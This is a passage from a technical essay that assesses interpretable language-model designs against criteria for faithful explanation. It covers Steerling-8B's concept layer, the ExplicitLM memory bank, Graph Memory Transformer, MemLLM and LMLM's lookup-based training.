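Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. The distinction is useful because a design can achieve one without the other. For example, a variable labelled "sports" might perfectly predict the effect of every intervention while also carrying information about gender that the label omits. The thresholds for agreement and coverage are free choices, so whether a model counts as interpretable in this sense depends on where someone sets them.

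### A line of text under the same conditions

The definition does not depend on the form of the explanation, so it also applies to a readable memory with entries such as (Napoleon, place of birth) → Ajaccio.

| Condition | What the design provides | What someone must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | A program puts the entry's text where the model reads it | Whether the entry on display is the one the program used |
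| Agreement | An edited value appears wherever the program copies it | Whether the rest of the answer follows the edit |
| Validity | Nothing in general | Whether training included changed and missing entries |
| Interpretation | The entry is its own description | Whether it concerns the right person and relation |
| Coverage | A log of the lookups | How much of the answer came from the weights instead |

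The clearest advantage of text is that people can read an entry directly, without having to work out what it means or train a second model to label it. The remaining risk is a mismatch, as with Napoleon III, but a reader can at least see it.

Agreement is harder because an entry has no numerical contribution attached, so someone has to state in words that if an editor changes the value to "Bastia", the answer should change to "Bastia". In a design that copies the value straight into the text, that one word will certainly change. But if the user then asks which sea the emperor's birthplace faces, or which airport is nearest to it, the model has to use the new value and ignore what its weights store about Ajaccio. That stored knowledge could make the answer differ from the prediction.

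That test is harder to interpret if every entry in training was true, because the model has then never had to continue a passage in which the store contradicts the rest of the text. It might disregard "Bastia" because the edited text is so unusual, even though it normally relies on the store. A failed edit is a reason for suspicion, but researchers have to check the training data before drawing a conclusion.

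The share of an answer that the memory store accounts for varies from answer to answer. Suppose a model writes that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, went to school in Brienne and crowned himself emperor in 1804. If it looked up only the birthplace, the store accounts for one of the three facts, and showing that entry alone would make the answer seem better documented than it is.

### Steerling-8B, a model with readable concepts

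The main built-in alternative to a store of readable facts is a set of readable concepts. A concept here is any topic or style that a person would recognise, such as Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm. Guide Labs built its model Steerling-8B around a list of 33,732 concepts. It trained the model on 1.35 trillion tokens, according to its February 2026 release announcement, *Steerling-8B*.

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 masked positions and fills them in over many steps, beginning with those it is most confident about, rather than writing one token after another. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly so that measurements of a word's importance would be valid. The model constantly sees masked tokens during training, so it learns to treat a mask as missing information, and masking an input word is therefore a fair way to measure how much the word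 mattered. But their measure moves the word's vector in small steps from the masked value to the real one and adds up the changes in the score. Masked training covers both ends of that path but not the mixtures in between, which correspond to no word, so validity is clearer for removing a word outright than for the measure they use.

The concept layer sits between the last transformer layer and the output. It takes the final hidden vector $h$ and splits it into a sum $\hat{k}$ of vectors for known concepts, a sum $\hat{u}$ of vectors for 101,196 unknown concepts that the model finds for itself, and a residual:

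$$\varepsilon=h-\hat{k}-\hat{u}$$

Because the output layer is linear, the score for each token splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\underbrace{W_y\cdot\hat{k}}_{\text{known concepts}}+\underbrace{W_y\cdot\hat{u}}_{\text{unknown concepts}}+\underbrace{W_y\cdot\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}$$

Here $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for token $y$. The first term splits into one number for each known concept. For "Ajaccio", the result might be 3.1 from "Corsica", 1.4 from "French history", 2.0 from unknown concepts and 0.9 from the residual, for a total of 7.4 (these numbers are also invented). The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, which keeps the list fairly short.

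The list identifies topics but doesn't state that Napoleon was born in Ajaccio, and a wrong answer of "Bastia" could come with much the same breakdown. A reader would learn that the model was drawing on something related to Corsica, which helps in spotting an answer based on the wrong topic but not in checking a fact.

The three parts always add up to $h$ because the residual absorbs any difference, so the output layer receives the same vector it would have received without the concept layer. The sum would be just as exact with arbitrary numbers in place of the concepts, so its exactness doesn't show that the concepts matter to the predictions. For the same reason, editing a concept changes the output only if the residual stays at its old value. Training ties the concepts to the predictions. It rewards known concepts for matching labels on the text, trains the unknown ones to reproduce the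 rest of $h$, and randomly blanks out part of the residual so that the model doesn't rely on it too heavily.

An earlier, stricter design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) passed only the concept vectors to the output, with no residual. Madsen and colleagues later tried removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They kept it after the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing gives 25%, levelled off around 31% instead of 36%.

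Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by adding up the absolute sizes of the three terms and computing the share that comes from concepts. Coverage was 87.6% in the main model and 89.3% after instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model answer requests. That share includes the unknown concepts, which have no label until someone interprets them after training, much like the features of a sparse autoencoder. Large terms can also cancel each other out. If known concepts contribute +6, unknown ones −5 and the residual +1, coverage is 92%, yet the residual makes up half of the final score of 2.

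### What the constraint costs

Ismail and colleagues called interpretability a fixed tax. At three model sizes, models with a concept layer scored slightly below ordinary ones, and the gap did not widen as the models grew. Madsen and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training next-token and diffusion models, with and without concepts, at several sizes for each of four compute budgets. They then fitted a curve to the best loss at each budget (the loss is the logarithm of perplexity or, for diffusion models, an estimate of its upper bound).

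Loss fell slightly faster with extra compute in models with the concept layer, so there is no sign that the layer imposes a growing penalty. According to the fitted curves, ten times the compute cuts the loss of next-token models by about 15% with concepts and 13% without. Madsen and colleagues do not count this as a benefit, because the concept library has a fixed size and makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of the 8-billion-parameter one. This handicaps the smallest concept models and makes the later improvement look steeper.

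This is good evidence against a penalty that grows quickly, but the direct comparison covers a narrower range than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. The ordinary and concept models share compute budgets only from about $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, a factor of ten. Steerling used $7.6\times10^{22}$, and the comparison includes no ordinary model at that budget. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, but its actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. The models in this comparison also kept the residual, so the evidence for a small penalty applies only to a design that lets information bypass the concepts.

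At full size, the only available comparison is with other developers' models. The averages below cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones, so the two columns are not comparable.

| Model | Base model, average score | Instruction-tuned, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
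| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues say the base model is within about 10% of its peers on average, which is roughly right. After instruction tuning, the shortfall is about 26%. The peers are small models from 2023 to early 2025, so neither figure shows how such a design would compare with current systems.

It is unclear how much of the gap is due to the concepts. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the peers used 2 to 16 times as much compute. They also report mistakes in pre-training that were unrelated to the concepts. The corpus contained too little mathematics and code, and a schedule that masked too much of the text lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Training on a further 150 billion tokens repaired much of this, but the base model still scored 46.4 on MMLU, while the four strongest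 peers scored between 63.7 and 65.9.

### Do the labels mean what they seem to mean?

Steerling's labels came from other language models, one of which tagged 44 million short passages. Madsen and colleagues grouped the tags into clusters, had the same model name each cluster and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then applied the resulting labels to the whole training corpus. When the smaller model labelled passages it had not seen, an AI judge rated the labels' relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. So the labels Steerling learned from were mostly reasonable but often loose.

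A cluster can have a fluent name and still be meaningless, so the team also had people evaluate the concepts. In the first phase, nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, without seeing the label. They tried to name the concept behind each list and rated how coherent it was. Across 100 concepts, they judged that a recognisable concept was present in 55% of responses and that the list was incoherent or noisy in 17%.

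In the second phase, eight annotators rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less, so the raters were not approving every plausible name.

The study is small, but it gives decent evidence that most of the labels suit the text they came from. Because the labels existed before the model did, it doesn't show that a variable inside Steerling represents what its label describes, which the interpretation condition requires. The closest test of that uses an AI judge to rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly fit its label. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means mostly on topic with minor noise and 3 means a partial match.

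### Training passages that resemble the answer

Steerling can also show passages from its training data next to an answer. Madsen and colleagues state that this retrieval measures similarity, not causation. They do not estimate how the answer would change if a passage were missing from the training data, because the calculation would be intractable at their scale.

The system averages Steerling's internal vectors over a piece of the answer and searches an index of 11 billion training passages for the closest matches. A different model produced the index's vectors, so a small network first translates Steerling's vector into that model's format. This weakens even the claim about similarity, because by the paper's own criterion the scores should reflect how Steerling itself represents the passages, and that would be guaranteed only if Steerling had encoded them.

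For the sentence about Napoleon, the system might return a page about his childhood in Corsica. If the page names the town, a reader could use it to check the town given in the sentence, but could not conclude that Steerling learned the fact from that page.

### Objections and replies

Steerling's concept layer comes after 32 ordinary transformer layers, which are still opaque. If "Corsica" becomes active after Napoleon's name, the breakdown gives its share of the score for "Ajaccio" but not how the earlier layers activated the concept. Madsen and colleagues concede this limit, offering a guarantee for specific questions about an output and saying that they do not claim the entire model is understandable. Ismail and colleagues also describe a way to trace a concept back to the input words that activated it, but the calculation runs through the same opaque layers, so it ranks the words without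 explaining what the model did with them. Readable memory has a milder version of the problem, since people can read what the network requests but not why it makes a request at that point or why it requests that item.

Another objection is that a concept can carry hidden information, a problem known as concept leakage, as in the example of "sports" and gender. Leakage can arise because the main objective still rewards prediction, so training tends to put extra information in a concept's activation if that improves the next guess. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels during pre-training, always at first and half the time later on. This precaution matters. When they phased it out completely in a smaller model, the fit between concepts and labels stalled near 2.6 out of 5 instead of reaching about 3.7.

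They also penalised overlap between known and unknown concepts. The overlap measure fell to 1.55 in the main model but rose to 2.86 after instruction tuning, and they are unsure why. Leakage remains possible because the measure detects only linear overlap, so it would miss gender hidden in "sports" if the unknown concepts contained no information about gender. A text entry leaves less room for leakage because the model receives the same words that a person sees.

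A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes Guide Labs' method as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signal that people use to check it. Such training can improve the signal without changing what the signal was supposed to reveal. Steerling is trained to make its concept activations match labels, so the activations could match the labels without affecting the output.

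Interventions answer this better than the exact sum, which the residual would guarantee in any case. Madsen and colleagues injected the vector for each of 72 random concepts while the model was writing, and had an AI judge score the text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality. Late in pre-training, injection raised the average presence score from 0.03 to 1.07, so the concept vectors clearly can affect the output. But quality fell from 1.11 to 0.97, and roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any injection strength. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better combined score (1.16) than injection (1.02).

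Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to injections, rewarding it for activating the injected concept and for using words typical of it. The combined score for injection rose to 1.15. This improves control, but it is weaker evidence about explanation, because a model that has learned to follow an injected concept may still write its ordinary answers without depending on the concepts that the breakdown credits. Settling that would require removing those concepts from ordinary answers, holding the residual fixed, and checking whether the text changes. The same doubt applies to readable memory, since a model could learn to perform lookups while still answering from its weights.

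The fourth objection comes from the medical test of March 2026, in which steering Steerling's concepts undid more correct detections of hazards than it corrected missed ones. The best of the main settings switched off the hazard-related concepts, which ought to make a model less likely to mention a hazard, yet this corrected 17 of 85 misses. Switching off random concepts corrected even more, 26. Basu and colleagues also tried setting each relevant concept to a high level, the 95th percentile of its activations in cases that the model had caught. This corrected 19 misses but undid 24 of 47 correct detections.

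They suggest that the concepts contribute almost nothing to the output, since 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. That figure is weak evidence because it leaves about 27 of the 33,732 concepts active, as expected from a model that uses at most 32 at a time. More tellingly, they also found that hazard-related concepts were hardly more active in the cases the model caught than in those it missed.

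There are better reasons not to judge the design by this test. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so it had little ability at the task to bring out. If a model flags about 36% of hazards more or less at random, as Steerling did in the physician-written cases, drawing a fresh answer would fix about 36% of the misses and undo about 64% of the correct detections. Switching off random concepts fixed 31% of the misses and undid 62% of the correct detections.

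Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* notes that the Steerling-8B it demonstrates is a base model without instruction tuning, so it was a poor candidate for following a triage prompt. The steering described in the post adds concept vectors at positions the model has not yet filled in, whereas Basu and colleagues overwrote the activations. Basu and colleagues' test still shows that readable concepts are not enough to make errors correctable, and nobody has yet shown that they are enough on a comparable task.

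Even a perfect intervention on concepts might not have helped much. Only about 8% of Steerling's concepts fall under medicine, although Basu and colleagues describe the whole list as medical. A concept such as "drug interactions" also marks a topic, while spotting the hazard often depends on a fact, such as which two drugs are dangerous together. A readable store would hold that fact as an entry a pharmacist could check and correct, but the model would still have to look it up at the right moment and use it.

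## Readable memory banks inside the network

A model can learn when to fetch a fact and how to use it if the lookup is part of the network and is trained with the rest of it. According to Zhoubian and colleagues, an earlier model, PlugLM, replaced some feed-forward layers with a plug-in memory of keys and values that its developers could update without retraining the whole model. PlugLM's entries were vectors, but Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer a bank of one million short texts in *ExplicitLM*, first posted in November 2025. Unlike RAG, which adds documents to the input, ExplicitLM fetches entries during its computation, separately in each layer.

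### One million lines of text

Each entry in the bank is a row of 16 token numbers. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio" into numbers and back into words, so anyone can print the bank as readable text. Sixteen tokens can hold that sentence, but not one that also gives Napoleon's titles and full date of birth. All layers share the bank, so correcting an entry corrects it for every layer.

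Yu and colleagues filled the bank from Wikipedia, choosing passages that were dense with facts, agreed with other sources and covered many subjects. Each entry has an identifier that points to its source. The bank has a fixed size, so adding a fact means overwriting an old entry.

By default, 200,000 entries (20%) stay frozen during training. These hold explicit knowledge, such as the US president's name or the Eiffel Tower's height. Training can rewrite the other 800,000, which are meant for what the paper calls implicit knowledge, such as grammar and loose associations between ideas.

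### Searching two lists instead of a million keys

To retrieve an entry, a layer turns its current activation into a query vector $q$. Every entry has a key vector, and the layer finds the 16 keys with the highest dot product with $q$. Comparing $q$ with a million keys in every layer would be very slow, so ExplicitLM uses product keys, a search method from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*. It follows the version in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), except that each key there leads to a single-neuron network instead of a line of text.

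The model doesn't store a million separate keys. It stores two lists of 1,000 half-length vectors, called sub-keys, and each entry's key joins one sub-key from each list. That gives 1,000 × 1,000 combinations. The search also splits the query into two halves, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the score of a full key is then the sum of two smaller scores:

$$q\cdot[c;c']=q_1\cdot c+q_2\cdot c'$$

An invented bank of nine entries shows how the search works. The query is (3, 1, 2, 5), so its halves are (3, 1) and (2, 5). Both lists contain the sub-keys (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which score 4, 3 and 1 in the first list and 7, 2 and 5 in the second. The table gives the total for each entry, with columns ordered by score.

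| | Second half (1, 1): 7 | Second half (0, 1): 5 | Second half (1, 0): 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (1, 1): 4 | Napoleon was crowned in 1804: 11 | Napoleon III was born in Paris: 9 | Corsica is an island: 6 |
| First half (1, 0): 3 | Napoleon was born in Ajaccio: 10 | Napoleon died on Saint Helena: 8 | Paris is in France: 5 |
| First half (0, 1): 1 | The Space Needle is in Seattle: 8 | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris: 6 | Bastia is in Corsica: 3 |

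To find the best two entries, the program takes the best two sub-keys from each list and adds up only their four combinations, shown in the top left of the table. It then selects the coronation (11) and the birthplace (10) without computing the other five totals.

This shortcut always finds the best two entries. An entry in the bottom row can't be one of them, because the two entries above it in the same column have the same second half and a better first half, so both score higher. The same argument works for any number of candidates.

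The saving is trivial for nine entries but large for a million, where the search compares each half of the query with 1,000 sub-keys and then checks 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. By the cost formula in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, this takes about 1/800 of the work of comparing the query with every key.

### Picking one entry and learning from the choice

ExplicitLM then picks one of the candidates by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Dividing by length can change the order. In the toy bank, the coronation's key had ranked above the birthplace's partly because it was longer, but by cosine similarity the birthplace scores 0.92 and the coronation 0.88.

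Picking a single entry causes a problem for training. If a small change to the query leaves the same entry on top, the output stays the same, and training gets no hint about which way to move the query. ExplicitLM uses a method that Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It gives each candidate a weight:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp((s_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp((s_j+g_j)/\tau)}$$

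Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity, $g_i$ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. If the noise adds 0.2 to the birthplace entry and subtracts 0.1 from the coronation entry, and the temperature is 0.5, the weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The model uses only the text of the birthplace entry because it has the higher weight. When training adjusts the query, however, it treats the layer as if it had used a mixture of both entries in those proportions. The query can then move toward whichever entry would have helped more. This is an approximation, and *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a lower temperature reduces its bias but makes the estimates more erratic.

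The noise lets the model try entries that it would otherwise never pick, but the formula as printed adds a lot of it. With Gumbel noise, the model picks a candidate with probability $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$, whatever the temperature. In the toy bank, it would pick the birthplace only 51% of the time. Among 16 candidates, it would pick an entry that matched the query perfectly only 33% of the time, even if the other 15 pointed the opposite way. The program may scale up the similarities first, and developers usually switch such noise off after training, but the paper mentions neither. If the noise stayed on, the same question could fetch different entries on different runs, and nobody could reliably reproduce a trace.

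Training minimises a sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_{\text{sim}}L_{\text{sim}}+\lambda_{\text{div}}L_{\text{div}}$$

The first, $L_{\text{CE}}$, is the ordinary language-modelling loss. The relevance loss $L_{\text{sim}}$ falls when the query resembles the token vectors of the entries it favors. The diversity loss $L_{\text{div}}$ rises when the candidates resemble each other, which discourages the model from retrieving 16 versions of the same sentence. The two $\lambda$ values weight the relevance and diversity losses. None of the three losses rewards an entry for being true or for forming a sentence.

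### Results against a model without the bank

Yu and colleagues compared ExplicitLM with an ordinary transformer on three tasks. In object prediction, the model gets a subject and a relation, such as Napoleon and place of birth, and must pick the missing object from a set that includes five wrong ones. In relation reasoning, it gets the subject and object and must identify how they are related. In fact verification, it must judge whether a statement is true, and half the statements are false because the researchers swapped a token. The table gives accuracy, with the ordinary transformer first in each pair.

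| Fine-tuning samples | Object prediction | Relation reasoning | Fact verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.86% → 28.42% | 38.27% → 70.02% | 61.71% → 66.03% |
| 25,000 | 22.16% → 63.12% | 79.99% → 87.85% | 71.49% → 79.79% |
| 50,000 | 30.23% → 73.90% | 83.80% → 90.41% | 83.34% → 86.25% |
| 75,000 | 40.64% → 79.76% | 87.66% → 92.12% | 86.40% → 88.74% |
| 100,000 | 56.80% → 80.94% | 91.91% → 92.73% | 88.92% → 89.75% |

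The gains in object prediction are large, but the two models did not have the same information. Yu and colleagues drew all the test questions from frozen entries and excluded those entries from the training data, which stops either model from scoring well by memorising the answers. But ExplicitLM still had every tested fact in its bank, while the ordinary transformer had no copy to consult. The paper does not make clear whether the exclusion covered the Wikipedia text used in pre-training or only the later fine-tuning. The ordinary transformer had therefore read the facts only in pre-training, if at all.

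This is a good test of whether ExplicitLM can use facts it was not trained on, and it clearly can. It doesn't show that a bank inside the network is better than other ways of supplying the same facts. The natural comparison would be with the same transformer using a search engine over the same 200,000 lines of text. The paper lists several drawbacks of RAG but does not test a RAG system.

The ordinary transformer's low starting score also inflates the 3.62-fold improvement in object prediction that Yu and colleagues stress for 10,000 samples. If the task is a choice among six items, as the description suggests, guessing would score about 17%, more than twice what the ordinary transformer managed. Either that model had not yet learned the task, or the scoring was stricter than described. ExplicitLM's 24-point lead with 100,000 samples is more convincing, although the ordinary transformer was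 still improving quickly, gaining 16 points between 75,000 and 100,000 samples while ExplicitLM gained one.

The ordinary transformer also did surprisingly well on facts it supposedly lacked, reaching 92% in relation reasoning. It probably relied on general patterns, just as someone who has never heard of Napoleon could still guess that a person and a town are linked by birth or residence. A high score in relation reasoning or fact verification is therefore weak evidence that a model looked anything up.

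### The 800,000 entries that training rewrites

The paper's abstract describes every entry as human-readable. This is true of the frozen entries because they keep the Wikipedia text that Yu and colleagues stored in them. The other 800,000 entries also start as Wikipedia text, but training changes them.

The changes use an exponential moving average, which mixes a little of a new value into the old one at each step. Averaging works for vectors but makes no sense for token numbers, because they are arbitrary labels. The average of the numbers for "Paris" and "Rome" would be the number of some unrelated token. The program presumably averages vectors and then finds the nearest tokens, but the paper doesn't explain this step. Every token number stands for some piece of text, so the result will always print as text, though the 16 pieces might not form a phrase.

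Yu and colleagues give no examples of rewritten entries and don't measure how many still make sense. There is reason to doubt that most do. The paper defines implicit knowledge as knowledge that is hard to state explicitly, so a 16-token statement of it would be surprising, and none of the losses favors legible text. The source identifiers may also become misleading, because an entry's identifier would still lead to a Wikipedia passage after training had replaced the words that came from it.

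The experiments suggest that freezing more entries would partly solve this problem. When Yu and colleagues varied the frozen share, relation reasoning was best at about 40% for most amounts of training data. They suggest that with fewer frozen entries, too many updates may corrupt basic representations. They could apparently have frozen twice their default number of entries without losing accuracy on that task. Until someone checks the rewritten entries, an inspector can count on being able to read only the 200,000 frozen entries out of the million.

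### Readable entries behind unreadable keys

Even a frozen entry shows what the model retrieved but not why. By the paper's formulas, both stages of the search compare the query with keys, and the query and keys are all learned vectors. Neither stage uses the entry's text, though the relevance loss encourages queries to resemble the text they retrieve.

If an editor changes "Ajaccio" to "Bastia" in the entry about Napoleon's birth, the entry keeps its key and should come up for the same questions as before. But if the editor needs space for a new fact and replaces the entry with the height of the Eiffel Tower, the key will still match questions about Napoleon's birth, and the model might never retrieve the new text for questions about the tower. Adjusting the key is not simple either, because 1,000 entries share each sub-key, and changing it would affect them all. Further training could fix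 this, but then the edit would no longer be a quick correction to a line of text. The paper gives the need to update facts, such as the name of the president, as a reason for the design, but it includes no experiment that tests how editing an entry affects the model's answer.

### Correct answers without a relevant entry

Yu and colleagues also recorded what the layers retrieved during relation reasoning. With 100,000 training samples, at least one layer retrieved a relevant entry for 71% of correct answers, compared with 23% of wrong ones. The pattern was similar with less training data.

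So 29% of the correct answers had no relevant entry in any layer. Based on the hit rates and its overall accuracy on this task (92.7%), the model answered roughly 97% of questions correctly when it had a hit and 83% when it had none. When there was no hit, a user who opened the log would find only irrelevant text beside an answer that was probably correct.

The difference between 71% and 23% doesn't establish Yu and colleagues' conclusion that successful retrieval contributes directly to accuracy, because something else could cause both the hit and the correct answer. Napoleon appears in thousands of documents, so a model may form a clear internal representation of him, which would help it both produce a good query and answer without the entry. For an obscure mayor, it might fail at both. Hits and correct answers would then occur together even if the model didn't use what it retrieved.

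The best way to separate these explanations is to intervene. In the paper's last experiment, Yu and colleagues replaced the top candidate with the entry most relevant to the correct answer in the two layers where hits were most common. Accuracy in relation reasoning with 100,000 samples rose from 90.5% to 92.25%. Since the replacement gives every question a hit, accuracy should have reached about 97% if hits alone explained the difference, but the actual gain was less than a third of that. Entries fetched by the unchanged layers may have interfered, but the result suggests that most of the correlation has another cause.

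The results for object prediction were similar. Substituting the ideal entry raised accuracy from 79.12% to 81.00%. The test questions were made from the entries, so the ideal entry should contain the answer, but the model still got 19% of the questions wrong. Much of the remaining error therefore seems to come from failing to use the right text rather than failing to find it. The small gain is also uncertain, because the paper's main results report 80.94% for the same setup without the substitution. The two measurements without it differ by 1.82 points, almost as much as the 1.88-point gain.

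ExplicitLM's 24-point advantage over the ordinary transformer in object prediction, where only ExplicitLM had the facts, is better evidence that the bank matters. That advantage reflects the bank as a whole and does not identify which entry produced a particular answer. The log alone can't identify that entry either, because each layer retrieves separately. If a 12-layer model fetched one entry per layer for each token, a ten-token answer would come with 120 entries, and the user would have to work out which of them affected the answer.

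### Unreadable slots and readable triples

*Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (Zanarini, Ferrari and Lamma, 2026) replaced the feed-forward layer in each of 16 transformer blocks with 128 learned vectors, called slots, and a table of preferred moves between them. The model finds the slots closest to a token's vector, selects others as a destination and adds the difference between the two positions to the vector. Anyone can follow a token from slot to slot, and the moves are part of the computation. Switching the memory off made the model repeat itself almost constantly, so the model clearly depends on the slots.

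But the slots have no text, and nothing in the memory corresponds to a fact such as Napoleon's birthplace, so people have to infer what the slots do. In one passage about politics, a slot in a late block collected verbs such as "citing" and "defending", and passed some of them to a slot that handled prepositions. People label these slots by reading examples afterward, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The routes through the last block reveal very little, because about 95% of tokens in three test passages ended up at the same slot. The slots also kept changing while the researchers evaluated the model, so an inventory made before the model read a text might be out of date afterward. Zanarini and colleagues claim only "structural interpretability", not full transparency, which is a fair description.

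In *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network, called the Structured Knowledge Hunter, to select facts from a table or database. Each fact is a triple of entity, attribute and value. Templates turn the selected triples into sentences, which an ordinary language model uses to write its text. When a user in a sample conversation asked about admission to Prince Gong's Mansion in Beijing, the Hunter selected (Prince Gong's Mansion, ticket, 40 yuan) and the model gave that price. The user can read the same words that the language model received, whereas each layer in ExplicitLM receives an entry in the middle of a calculation.

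The selection also helped the model stay close to its source. On a task that turns basketball statistics into match reports, 97.5% of the stated facts agreed with the statistics in an automatic check, up from 94.7% for the same language model (BART) without the Hunter. Three graduate students rated reports on 30 games and scored the version with the Hunter higher for accuracy (4.03 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for BART alone) but lower for fluency (3.73, compared with 4.27). The Hunter did less well when a conversation didn't clearly call for a fact. It could then select nothing, and the reply might contain little information. As with RAG, agreement with the source doesn't prove that the model used it.

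*MemLLM* (2024) makes the request readable too. It fine-tunes an existing language model to write commands that store triples and look them up, and its developers built a store of 111 million triples. A request for (Napoleon, place of birth) is ordinary text, so a person can read both the request and the result. If the answer is wrong, that person can check whether the model wrote a bad triple, made a bad request or misused a good result, a diagnosis that ExplicitLM's query vectors don't allow.

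MemLLM's readable format covers only 96 kinds of relation, so facts that don't fit one of them have to stay in the weights. The model had also learned many facts before it was fine-tuned to use the store. Fine-tuning taught it to look up a fact such as Napoleon's birthplace but didn't remove that fact from the weights, so the model can fall back on what it had already learned when a lookup finds nothing.

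## Training a model to look facts up instead of memorising them

A group at Cornell University teaches lookups from the first step of pre-training, earlier than MemLLM's developers do, so that training puts less pressure on the model to memorise the facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) describes the final form of the group's LMLM method. A large model marks facts in a small sample of text, and smaller models learn from that sample to mark the whole corpus. A program then collects the facts in a database, and training skips the marked values. The group's second design, Co-LMLM, follows the same outline but replaces the written lookup request with a vector.

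### Marking the facts

OpenAI's GPT-4o annotated the sample of 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and 1,000 from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It was instructed to find every fact of the form (entity, relation) → value, to use full names for entities and reusable names for relations, and to insert a lookup only after the text had mentioned both the entity and the relation. In "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio", the lookup belongs just before "Ajaccio".

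The position matters because a language model writes from left to right. GPT-4o could read a whole passage before annotating it, so some of its lookups relied on words that came later. If a passage opens with "He was born in Ajaccio" and names Napoleon only in the next sentence, GPT-4o can still write the lookup (Napoleon, place of birth) in the first. A model composing the passage would not yet have the name it needs for that lookup.

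To remove such cases, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, on GPT-4o's annotations and deliberately stopped before it had learned them well. Requests that this model couldn't predict from the preceding text had a high loss, so they discarded the 10% with the highest loss. They then trained another copy of Llama on the remaining annotations and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

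On Wikipedia passages held out for testing, the filter slightly lowered the annotating model's average loss on lookups, from 0.082 to 0.079. Including Wikipedia passages in the sample mattered more, since a model trained only on SQuAD had a loss of 0.118. These figures measure agreement with annotations by another AI model, so they don't show how many of the resulting facts are true.

The database contains 54.6 million triples, with 9.5 million different entities and 8.5 million different relation names. Each relation name appears in only about six triples on average, so the instruction to reuse names can't have worked very well, and the database probably contains "birth date", "birthday" and "date of birth" as separate relations. With so many names, a model can't be expected to guess the exact name the database uses for a fact, so the lookup has to be approximate.

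### One sentence in training

After annotation, the sentence "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio" contains "Ajaccio" twice, once as the result returned by the database and once as ordinary text. Four special markers separate the parts of the lookup.

| Part of the training text | Where it comes from in use | Does it count in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleon was born in | The user or the model | Yes |
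| Marker that opens the lookup | The model | Yes |
| Napoleon | The model | Yes |
| Marker between entity and relation | The model | Yes |
| place of birth | The model | Yes |
| Marker that asks for the value | The model | Yes |
| Ajaccio | The database | No |
| Marker that closes the lookup | The program | No |
| Ajaccio | The model | Yes |

The loss is the ordinary one with a switch for each token:

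$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the value the database returns ("Ajaccio") and the closing marker, and 1 for everything else. Training therefore never rewards the model for predicting these masked tokens, but the model still reads them when it predicts the words that follow.

The second "Ajaccio" does count toward the loss, but it puts little pressure on an LMLM to memorise the town, because the model can copy the name from a few tokens back. To use invented numbers, if an ordinary model gives the town a probability of one in a thousand, its loss on that token is 6.9, and training pushes the weights hard toward remembering the town. If an LMLM has learned to copy and gives the town a probability of 0.98, its loss is 0.02, and training has almost nothing left to correct. Both parts of the design are necessary, because copying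 removes most of the pressure to memorise the town at the second "Ajaccio", and the mask stops training from teaching it at the first.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on a set of facts about invented authors. Under ordinary training, the loss on the values fell quickly, as expected if the model was memorising them. Under masked training, it stayed high. This is encouraging, but it applies only to values that the annotating model has marked. If the annotating model misses a fact, the value remains as ordinary text and the model learns it in the usual way.

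The researchers also tested whether to mark every fact, since a model might do better by memorising common ones. They trained an LMLM and an ordinary model for one pass over the data and compared their losses on each value. A large difference meant the fact was hard to learn without a lookup. They then trained models that looked up the hardest quarter of the facts, the hardest half, and so on up to all of them. Perplexity and factual accuracy improved as the share rose, with no loss of general language ability, so the main models look up everything that fits into a triple.

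### The same sentence in use

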